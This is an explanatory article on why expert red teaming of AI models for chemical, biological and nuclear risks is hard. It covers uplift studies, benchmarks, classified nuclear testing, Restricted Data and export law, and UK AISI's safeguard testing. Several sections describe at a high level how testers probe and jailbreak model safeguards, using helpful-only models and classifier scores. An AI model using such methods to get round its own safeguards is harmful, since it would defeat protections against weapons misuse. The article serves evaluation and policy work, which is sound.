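# Obstacles to expert red teaming of AI models for national security risks

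## Anthropic's biology tests and the obstacles it reported in 2023

Red teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do this before they release a new one. Testers try to coax the model into output it should not give, and the company uses what they find to measure the danger and to improve the safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, that stop the model from giving dangerous help. One branch of red teaming covers national security, in particular chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and tests whether a model could help someone build or use one. This work requires people who understand weapons. In October 2023 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, published an account of why working with those people had been difficult.

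For ordinary harms, Anthropic mostly used crowdworkers, who are paid for small tasks on online platforms. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how a crowdworker chatted with two models, tried to provoke them, and picked the more harmless reply. Results could vary a good deal with the worker's creativity, motivation and ability to spot flaws. The method is tolerable for insults or bad advice, which most people can recognise, but it fails for weapons because a crowdworker who asks about a pathogen cannot tell whether the answer is correct. The worker therefore flags an alarming reply that would never work and misses a dull but accurate one about laboratory technique.

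### The method and the biology pilot

Anthropic called its alternative "frontier threats red teaming" and described the method in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published in July 2023. The work starts with a threat model, which specifies who might cause harm, by what steps, and what help from a model would matter. Specialists with decades of experience work with the company to decide what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers must be to pose a danger. Causing harm often requires combining many correct pieces of information, so a single dangerous-sounding output is weak evidence that a model poses a threat.

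Next, the team probes the model. Anthropic estimated that subject specialists and language-model experts would together need 100 hours or more with a model to learn what it can really do in one field. The language-model experts are needed because a virologist does not necessarily know how to get the best out of a chatbot or how to "jailbreak" it (get past its refusals). Finally, the team turns what the specialists learned into automated tests, which the company can run on the next model without calling everyone back. Because the tests contain sensitive material, Anthropic wanted trusted outside partners and strong information security.

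In a trial run focused on biology, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months working with biosecurity experts. The experts used a secure interface built for the purpose, without the monitoring and enforcement tools on the public version of the model. Removing those tools lets testers measure the model's own abilities rather than the quality of the filters around it. The experts found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most of the areas they studied but more often in others. Larger models performed better than smaller ones.

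Anthropic concluded from this that a model without safeguards could speed up someone trying to misuse biology, compared with having only the internet. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with other available means, such as a search engine. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but growing fast, with real risk possible in two to three years. It also reported that fairly simple changes in training reduced harmful output, and that filters built on classifiers (models that sort text into dangerous and harmless) made it harder to collect the whole chain of information an attacker would need.

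Anthropic kept the detailed findings private because of their sensitivity, and its public account includes no scores. The account lists a measured comparison between a model and a search engine among the experiments still to be run. The 2023 claim about uplift is still some evidence, because it was the considered judgement of well-informed people, but nobody had yet measured uplift against a control group.

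### The four obstacles

Ten weeks later, in the October post, Anthropic listed what had made the work hard:

1. National security risks are complicated. Judging them takes expert and very sensitive knowledge, and depends on real-world scenarios of how someone might cause harm.
2. Red teaming was "more art than science". Testers had no standard process, and without a robust, repeatable one a company cannot be sure that the results reflect what a model can do, or compare different models against a shared baseline.
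3. In certain cases the testers must hold security clearances, the government's permission for a named person to see classified information. Cleared testers may then be unable to tell the developer what they found outside a classified environment (computers and rooms approved for such information), and the developer may be unable to understand or fix the problem fully.
4. A model might output controlled information, meaning information whose possession or transfer the law restricts, and the test itself could then have legal consequences.

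Anthropic asked for standardised processes, legal safeguards and secure ways of sharing information. It urged policymakers to create a legal safe harbor that would protect companies from legal repercussions for testing models for CBRN risks with governments and third parties. The safe harbor might include a "responsible disclosure protocol" for laboratories to share sensitive findings. In July the company had said it was already piloting its own disclosure process.

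These requests correspond to the second, third and fourth obstacles, but none would increase the supply of experts. The biology pilot mostly ran into the first two obstacles, because much dangerous biology is in the open literature. Secrecy and the law are greater obstacles in the nuclear field, where government specialists ended up doing the testing themselves.

### Are there too few experts?

The first obstacle Anthropic reported was that the work needs expert and very sensitive knowledge. It did not say that this expertise was scarce, and its July post had pointed to "a wealth of expertise within national security communities".

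A rough sum supports the cheerful view. Take 100 hours per test, the four CBRN domains, four model releases a year and five developers:

100 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 8,000 hours a year

At about 1,600 working hours each, that is five full-time people. The inputs are illustrative, and 100 hours was Anthropic's minimum. Nobody is an expert in all four domains, and a sensible developer would want several opinions in each. Multiplying by ten to allow for all of this gives fifty people, which is still a small number for a country with national laboratories and a large biodefence establishment. Any shortage must be of people who combine subject knowledge, a clearance, skill with models and the willingness to do the work.

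Subject knowledge alone does not appear to be scarce. For *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, 15 specialists with PhDs wrote all 542 prompts by hand and put them through three rounds of expert review. For *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (2025), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues recruited ten biosecurity experts whose present or past employers included the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate and the US National Intelligence Council. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues also acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody who builds these tests has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. Everyone is therefore reasoning from past cases, and hiring more experts will not change that.

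The biosecurity experts in the 2023 pilot had to learn how to work with models on the job, and three years later developers were still supplying that skill separately. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic described an exercise that paired five PhD biologists with dedicated language-model experts for 16 hours. Pairing is a good workaround, and some organisations now hire for a mix of skills. Donoughe (2026) reported in *2025 in Review* that the biosecurity group SecureBio tripled its AI team in 2025, recruiting across virology, machine learning, software and policy. Subject specialists are still needed. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

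The evidence on whether experts are willing to do this work is indirect, but they will clearly do it for a contractor. For its Nova models, Amazon hired Deloitte for biology and a firm called Nemesys Insights for an exercise in which eight experts built threat plans over a six-hour cycle (Amazon, 2025). Anthropic has also developed biology tests with Deloitte. Amazon said it chose its partners partly for their earlier work with other developers. This makes sense for quality, but it means that rival companies may be drawing on some of the same people.

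The public evidence is thinnest on security clearances. Anthropic called cleared testers critical "in certain cases" but gave no number of them. A shortage is most plausible here because each added requirement shrinks the pool, but this is still a guess.

### From art to measurement

The second obstacle has a longer public record, at least in biology. Anthropic responded to this obstacle by running controlled trials alongside the expert sessions. The wider field moved slowly, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming.

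Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported early results from its biology tests. In a small study, novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with a Claude model and some with only the internet. The model gave the novices some uplift, but even the highest-scoring plan written with it contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. Expert red teamers reached different conclusions about the model. Some saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation, while others thought its planning had too many critical failures for an attack to succeed from end to end. These opinions are compatible, and they illustrate a problem with relying on expert opinion, which is that experts without an agreed question each answer a slightly different one. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key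 practical steps.

By September 2025, the findings had changed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan, which biodefence experts graded against a detailed rubric. The groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. This comparison was missing in 2023, and a second team could repeat it, but it still measures written plans rather than laboratory work. In 2024, Anthropic tested basic protocols in a real laboratory with eight people, too few to settle much. It saw no sign of uplift, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those without the model.

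In December 2025, the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group tried something more ambitious. They tried to turn expert knowledge about bacterial weapons into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that anyone can use to compare models. Ackerman and colleagues began with the threat model. Their ten experts divided the path to an attack into 9 categories and 27 elements, and then into 117 tasks, some technical and some operational. Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, and 1,361 remained after editing. The non-experts were included to imitate attackers with little training. Although the benchmark is an attempt at an open standard, the team gives the ordered list of tasks only to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint.

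In the next stage, described in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based writing, red teaming and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and prompts that would not reveal uplift, and kept 1,010.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) then tried the benchmark on an unnamed open-source model. Fifteen experts rated 942 answers, roughly 200 to 400 each, for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and how likely a user would be to accept the answer. Accuracy averaged 7.3 out of 10 and completeness 4.8. About 10% of the answers crossed the lower of two risk thresholds for accuracy, completeness and danger at once, and 1% crossed the higher. The team judged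 the risk fairly low.

The results still depend on the team's judgement. If an answer counts as risky when it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete, the share of risky answers rises from 10% to 47.6%, using the same ratings. (The team's breakdown puts this second measure between 76% and 94% in all nine categories, which makes an overall figure of 47.6% impossible, so one of the tables must be wrong.) The team also discarded expert scores that were far from the median. They report that this barely changed the results, but it removes some of the disagreement that makes expert judgement hard to standardise.

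The team also maintains that the benchmark takes far fewer resources than red teaming, but doesn't report the hours involved. If 15 people each rate 200 to 400 long answers, they produce 3,000 to 6,000 ratings. At two minutes per rating, that takes 100 to 200 hours, about as long as Anthropic spent on its whole biology pilot. The benchmark's main advantage is that evaluators can now test two models on the same questions.

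Expert red teaming has become more orderly. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), specialists in all four domains recorded their plans in a structured form, with a sample plan to show the expected detail. The plans went through quality control before other specialists evaluated them. Anthropic had its 2026 red teamers score uplift on a written scale from 0 to 4. Using this scale, two of the three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0, meaning it provided nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

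In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. But they complained that there were only three chemists, and that the finding relied so heavily on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten people.

Automated tests were supposed to reduce that dependence, but many are now too easy for the models. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks in dual-use biology are no longer informative, although a harder set still distinguishes between models. Someone has to keep writing harder tasks, so the work was always going to continue beyond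 the 100 hours spent in 2023.

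## Nuclear testing in a Top Secret cloud, and the law on controlled information

Anthropic could hire biologists to test its models for biological risks, but nuclear risks are harder to test. The people who know whether a bomb design would work mostly work for the US government or its contractors, and the law forbids them to share much of what they know. A company acting alone therefore lacks the answers it needs to write a good test. In the December 2024 system card for its o1 model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used no classified nuclear information in its tests and that it thought a full assessment would need the Department of Energy's help.

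Anthropic got that help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. They then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that ran until February 2025. Anthropic gave them access through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs separate data centres for Top Secret government work. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had operated in a Top Secret environment before.

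Outside experts usually test a model through an interface built by the company, as they did with Anthropic's model in the biology pilot. A weapons designer can't safely do that, because the questions themselves can reveal secrets. Asking whether a certain part would work at a certain thickness, for example, discloses that the thickness matters. NNSA staff therefore used the model inside the classified cloud, where they could ask whatever they liked and check the answers against what they knew without secret information leaving the cloud.

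The drawback of testing in a Top Secret cloud is that the developer can't watch. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own, and that the NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance. Neither party has published the results. The public therefore has no direct evidence of how much any Claude model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and has to trust the NNSA and Anthropic to handle the matter.

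### Getting the findings out

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic found a way to share more specific information than high-level guidance, which is little use to an engineer who has to fix a problem. According to Anthropic, the NNSA used its red teaming to write a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff, who used the indicators to build a classifier for conversations with Claude.

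Anthropic and the NNSA next had to check that the classifier worked. The NNSA could not share its classified material, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated synthetic ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the labels the prompts should have had. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

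Indicators are a clever way around the clearance problem, but they convey only some of the information. An engineer can learn from an indicator which subjects should raise an alarm, but not necessarily whether Claude's answer was correct or how close it came to something useful. That is enough to build a filter, but much less helpful for learning what the model knows or whether the next model is more dangerous than the last.

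In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Because the test was small, the finding of no false positives is the least well supported of these results.

Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of all harmless prompts. The chance that *n* harmless prompts in a row get through without a false alarm is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

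(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Anthropic did not publish *n*, but it can be estimated from the other figures. Because there were no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt. The misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so harmful prompts made up 3.8/5.2, or about 73%, of the test. The other 27% were harmless, or about 80 prompts if the total was 300. The upper bound is then 3/80, or nearly 4%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a hundred harmless nuclear conversations would have had about a 45% chance of producing no false alarms on those 80 prompts.

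A rate like that matters because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics is harmless. If there were 100,000 innocent nuclear conversations and 100 dangerous ones (both numbers are invented), the classifier, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would raise 1,000 false alarms and catch about 95 real cases, so fewer than one flag in ten would be real.

The calculation also holds only if real conversations resemble the test prompts, and they did not. Anthropic took the zero as a sign that the system would not flag legitimate discussion. But when it ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic, the classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The design is sensible, since false alarms from a first filter that takes little compute are acceptable if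 a later check catches them.

On the same assumptions, the 94.8% detection rate also means that the classifier missed about 11 of 220 harmful prompts, and the true rate for prompts of this kind could be from about 91% to 97%. Anthropic does not say whether it kept these prompts separate from the ones it used to refine the classifier. If it did not, the figure overstates the classifier's accuracy. Better evidence came by accident, when some of Anthropic's own red teamers, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts and the classifier caught them. However, Anthropic gives no count, and company testers may be less subtle than a real proliferator.

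In an October 2025 WIRED article on the project, several outside experts expressed deeper doubts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that if Claude's training data held no sensitive nuclear material, failing to extract any from the model would not show that the NNSA's questions were thorough. She said a classifier built on such a result would be a weak foundation for nuclear security. She also objected to giving lightly regulated companies a role so close to national secrets. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took the risk more seriously, at least for future models, but wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which scenario it was worried about. Anthropic answered that much of its safety work aims to build protections before risks arise, and that the classifier is an example.

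Khlaaf is right that a reassuring test result would be ambiguous, but a model could work out a secret without having read it. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to classified information to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design from the open literature. A model that can combine hundreds of physics papers might do some of the same work, and only people with access to the real designs can judge how well it has done. The experiment is also a reason not to panic, since the hardest part of building a bomb is getting the plutonium or enriched uranium. Stephenson's complaint is harder to answer. Without a public threat model, outsiders cannot tell whether the indicators cover the right things.

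### Does the testing still run?

In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, though some agencies were given six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Those uses went well beyond red teaming. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) found that Claude was available across the whole of Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees.

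By September, attitudes toward Anthropic had improved, at least outside the Pentagon. On 27 August a federal judge struck down one of the government's two designations of the company as a supply chain risk. The other was still before an appeals court. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) also reports that the Energy Department's top IT official had recently said "everybody wants" Claude.

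Wanting Claude as a tool is different from testing it for dangerous knowledge, though. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the red teaming stopped in February, continued or resumed. Anthropic had already listed the classifier among "past projects" before the dispute, when it announced a broader science partnership with the Energy Department. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data, also with Amazon. This gives the agency another place to use commercial software for classified nuclear work, but it isn't evidence that anyone is testing Claude there.

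The classifier is probably still running, because Anthropic uses it on its own traffic and needs nobody's permission. The testing that should keep it up to date is much easier to disrupt. A 2025 list of indicators reflects what NNSA staff learned from 2024 and 2025 models. If the testing has lapsed, the classifier is slowly going out of date, and Anthropic has no way of noticing.

There is also little sign that the arrangement spread. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with other large developers, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced doing so. Copying the classifier would in any case be easier than repeating the testing behind it. The indicators came from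 a year in which government staff questioned one company's models, and a second company would need the same staff to spend a year on its own models to learn what they can do.

### Secrets that nobody has to steal

The Top Secret cloud also solves a legal problem, at least for the people working inside it. Ordinary classification has been governed since 2009 by an executive order that lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. That does not cover a dangerous paragraph about a virus written by a private company's model from public papers.

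Different rules apply to nuclear weapons information. Congress created a separate category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and kept it in revised form in the 1954 act that still applies. The category covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is classified as soon as it exists, without any decision by an official and regardless of who produced it or how.

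The government has applied this rule to people who had not stolen any information. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, which a freelance writer had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. Months later others published similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech. In 2001 the Energy Department declared parts of a privately developed laser method for enriching uranium to be Restricted Data.

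No court appears to have ruled on whether machine-written text can be Restricted Data, but the definition does not require a human author. If a model derived a correct, still-secret detail of a warhead from public physics, the government could argue that the answer was Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it.

A tester who asked a model for Restricted Data would probably not go to prison. The act's most serious penalties are for people who acquire or pass on such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or who pass it on with reason to believe it will be used that way. A physicist who tested a model in good faith and told only her manager would be an unlikely target for prosecution. Current and former government employees and contractors, the people a developer would most like to hire, face a stricter rule. They commit an offence if they disclose what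 they know, or have reason to believe, is Restricted Data to anyone not authorised to receive it. The government can also go to court to block publication, as it did in 1979.

The company's practical position is more awkward than its position under criminal law. It now has, on ordinary servers, a transcript that may be classified. An uncleared company cannot tell a real design from a convincing invention, and people with clearances can't tell it, because Energy Department rules forbid them to confirm whether classified information that has reached the public is accurate. Confirming it would itself give away a secret. A cautious lawyer would advise the company not to run the test.

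The classifier reintroduces some of this problem. If it works, the conversations it flags in Claude's traffic are the ones most likely to contain Restricted Data, and they are on Anthropic's own systems, outside the classified cloud.

### Showing a screen to a colleague

Export law is broader, because it covers much unclassified information and applies even inside an American office. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data about weapons, the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civil and military uses, and the Energy Department's Part 810 regulation covers unclassified technology for things like reactors and enrichment plants.

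Under these rules, releasing technical data to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export") and may require a licence. Letting someone read the data on a screen or discussing it with them can count as a release. Permanent residents and people with asylum are generally exempt, but engineers on work visas are not, and AI companies employ many of them. If a red teamer gets a model to produce controlled missile data and shows the transcript to an Indian or British colleague on a work visa, the company may have broken the law.

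Information that is already public is generally exempt from the State and Commerce rules, and much of the information in a language model comes from public text. But a model can combine public facts into a procedure that nobody has published, and it is unclear whether that procedure counts as public. A company that guesses wrong can be penalized even if it acted in good faith, because the government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent.

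A rule based on nationality can affect more people than it targets. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The concern was cybersecurity, and the order restricted access to the models, not their outputs. It required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026), presumably because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026). A red team is much smaller than a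 customer base, and a company can staff one with only US citizens, but doing so shrinks an already small pool of testers.

### Two proposals called "safe harbor"

The safe harbor that Anthropic asked for in 2023 was meant to address legal risks of this kind. It is easy to confuse with a better-known proposal from March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, which addresses a different problem. Independent researchers often have to break the terms of service to test commercial models, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued. The paper asked companies to promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows sensible disclosure rules, and not to suspend the researchers' accounts.

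A company can make both promises now because it controls its own accounts and terms of service. It cannot exempt anyone from the Atomic Energy Act or the export rules. Only Congress can change those laws, although agencies can license particular transfers. A researcher who elicited a warhead detail would still be legally exposed even with every protection in the 2024 paper, and the protection Anthropic wanted would not stop a company from closing her account.

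Congress does not appear to have enacted either kind. The nearest attempt to help independent testers was a proposed exemption from copyright law for research on generative AI. The Librarian of Congress rejected it in October 2024, partly because copyright law was not what hindered the researchers.

Anthropic's focus seems to have shifted since then. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) asks for safe harbors for developers and governments that exchange intelligence about CBRN threats, and for developers that share defensive cybersecurity research, including data on jailbreaks. Neither is written for a tester whose model produces controlled information. The framework would require developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, and nuclear weapons are not among them. It would also bar outside evaluators from disclosing national security matters, which leaves the clearance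 problem largely unchanged.

A narrow safe harbor could let companies test their own models for nuclear secrets, provided the tester stops at the first suspicious answer, reports it to the NNSA and surrenders the transcript. This would protect little that the government has reason to punish, and it would give a company's lawyers a reason to allow the test. The case for dropping the idea is reasonable, because companies have less need to run these tests themselves if the government tests models in its own classified cloud, and a broad exemption could give cover to someone who wanted the secrets for other reasons. But companies can rely on government testing only while the government is willing to do it, and in February 2026 one presidential order put the whole relationship under review. Government testing also does nothing for a developer that has no such relationship.

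## The UK AI Security Institute: specialists inside government

The British government dealt with the shortage of suitable testers by hiring its own. In June 2023 its technology department had one AI researcher, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024), the testing body that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons.

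By May 2026 UK AISI had £360 million in government funding and about 100 staff from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its American counterpart was due to get about $10 million that year. The British figure presumably covers several years, but the gap is large even so.

### Pay, clearances and secret computers

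UK AISI pays well by civil service standards but poorly for the AI industry. A July 2026 advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary combines a base of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The government also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, which adds about £21,600. The Star reported that many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some called the job a "tour of duty". A tour of duty is temporary, so the institute probably has to keep replacing its machine learning researchers. Virologists should be easier to keep, since a university scientist who joined would probably get a raise.

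The chemical and biological team needs both subject specialists and model specialists. Another advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Engineering Lead- Chem Bio*, describes a team of machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and long-standing specialists in chemical and biological policy. The two groups therefore work together all year, not only during one pilot. The behavioural scientists are useful for measuring uplift.

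UK AISI sponsors people's vetting after hiring them, so it can recruit from a much wider pool than those who already hold clearances. Both posts require SC clearance, which allows regular access to secret material, and may also require Developed Vetting, a more intrusive check for top secret work. Applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years for SC and about ten for Developed Vetting, so a virologist who moved to London three years ago would struggle to get in.

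The engineering lead must also be a UK national. UK AISI apparently doesn't apply that rule to every post. The programme manager's advertisement encourages applicants of any nationality, and Xander Davies, who leads one of the institute's red teams, is American.

Cleared staff also need somewhere to do secret work. The engineering lead's duties include expanding the team's access to secure computers, and the programme manager has to work out what the team needs to use classified ones. These arrangements seem to have been unfinished in mid-2026, two years after NNSA specialists began questioning Claude in a classified cloud.

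The institute gets much of its knowledge of threats from the rest of government. The programme manager handles joint research and data-sharing with the Ministry of Defence, its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the UK Health Security Agency. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, to decide which hacking scenarios to worry about (AI Security Institute, *Our Research Agenda*). In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), a former top AI official at GCHQ who was then running the institute, described exercises with national security partners to plan for new AI capabilities.

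In October 2024 the AI Safety Institute argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to build national security information into their tests. This is the best argument for placing specialists inside government. A cleared civil servant may be able to read about what hostile groups have tried, whereas a contractor's biologist has to imagine what an attacker would ask. UK AISI does not disclose how much of that intelligence it uses in its chemical and biological tests.

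### Continuing work with OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, two companies gave the fullest public account of the institute's dealings with developers. They described their joint work with UK AISI and with the American testing centre, then called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of this work tested safeguards.

Both companies gave the testers prototypes of safeguards they had not yet released, and "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual guardrails. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the company also shared its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts during the tests because it would have kept banning the testers.

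Anthropic gave the testers its records of known vulnerabilities, its detailed content rules and descriptions of how its safeguards were built, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It also showed them its classifiers' scores, so they could tell how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, which an ordinary attacker can't see.

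Both companies worked with UK AISI over an extended period rather than arranging a single inspection before a launch. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. Anthropic's arrangement began as occasional consultation and grew into testing before and after release, with daily contact at critical times. A check in the last week before a launch leaves little time to fix problems, and any fixes go untested.

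The British and American testers found weaknesses in both companies' systems, and the companies patched them or redesigned the safeguards concerned.

Each party explained differently why the work went well. OpenAI credited the testers' combination of AI and national security expertise, and thought that continuing collaboration yields more than one-off evaluations. Anthropic emphasised deep access and sustained contact between technical teams. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute also credited access, including access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. These explanations are compatible and probably right, but they all come from participants who wanted the partnership to look good.

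The evidence that the safeguards improved is also second-hand. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that they had become substantially stronger, and that by the end a successful attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. OpenAI inferred that a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing. That is plausible, but the testers worked with the banning system off, and an attacker can open more than one account.

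UK AISI's testers could discuss their results with the engineers directly, which the NNSA could not do. The subject matter explains much of the difference. OpenAI's own policy defined what counted as biological misuse, so a tester could show that a filter had failed without revealing a state secret. Judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon may require secret knowledge, so the clearance problem could return in those cases. The Star reported that UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained, so even their unusually deep access has a limit.

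### What an outsider can check

In December 2025 UK AISI published two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers more than 30 models and compares them with human experts. UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. By 2025 the best models had outscored the biologists by 60%.

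This has to mean 60% of the experts' score, not 60 percentage points. On the same scale the models of 2022 were 0.4 below the biologists, and 38% minus 40 points would be less than zero. The best model's score in biology was therefore about:

0.38 × 1.6 ≈ 61%

That is far better than the experts, though it still leaves plenty of questions that the model got wrong.

UK AISI also measured uplift against a control group, by asking people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not success rates, so the increase in successes depends on how many people in the internet group succeeded. If 10% of them had, about 34% would have succeeded with a model, and if 40% had, about 76%.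 Both effects are large, but a policymaker might react to them quite differently.

Outsiders can check a fair amount of this. UK AISI explains who the experts were, how many questions they answered and how it scored the protocols, and it tested some model-written protocols in a laboratory to see whether they could work. It also gives away Inspect, its testing software. But outsiders can't repeat the tests, because the questions are private and UK AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks. It also chose not to compare named models or developers in the report. Someone who doubts that models now outperform biologists must either trust the institute or write new questions and hire new biologists to answer them.

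In its research agenda of May 2025, the AI Security Institute says that the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing the full scope of its methods. The agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science (research with both beneficial and harmful uses), which includes chemical and biological testing. The institute is much more open about hacking. The agenda describes a suite of more than 80 automated cyber tests, and the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists evaluations of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Two chemical and biological posts from October 2026 deal with specialised biological AI tools.

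This is a reasonable limit, because a public list of the weapons-related questions that models answer best would help people who want to cause harm. The list would also end up in training data and make the test unreliable.

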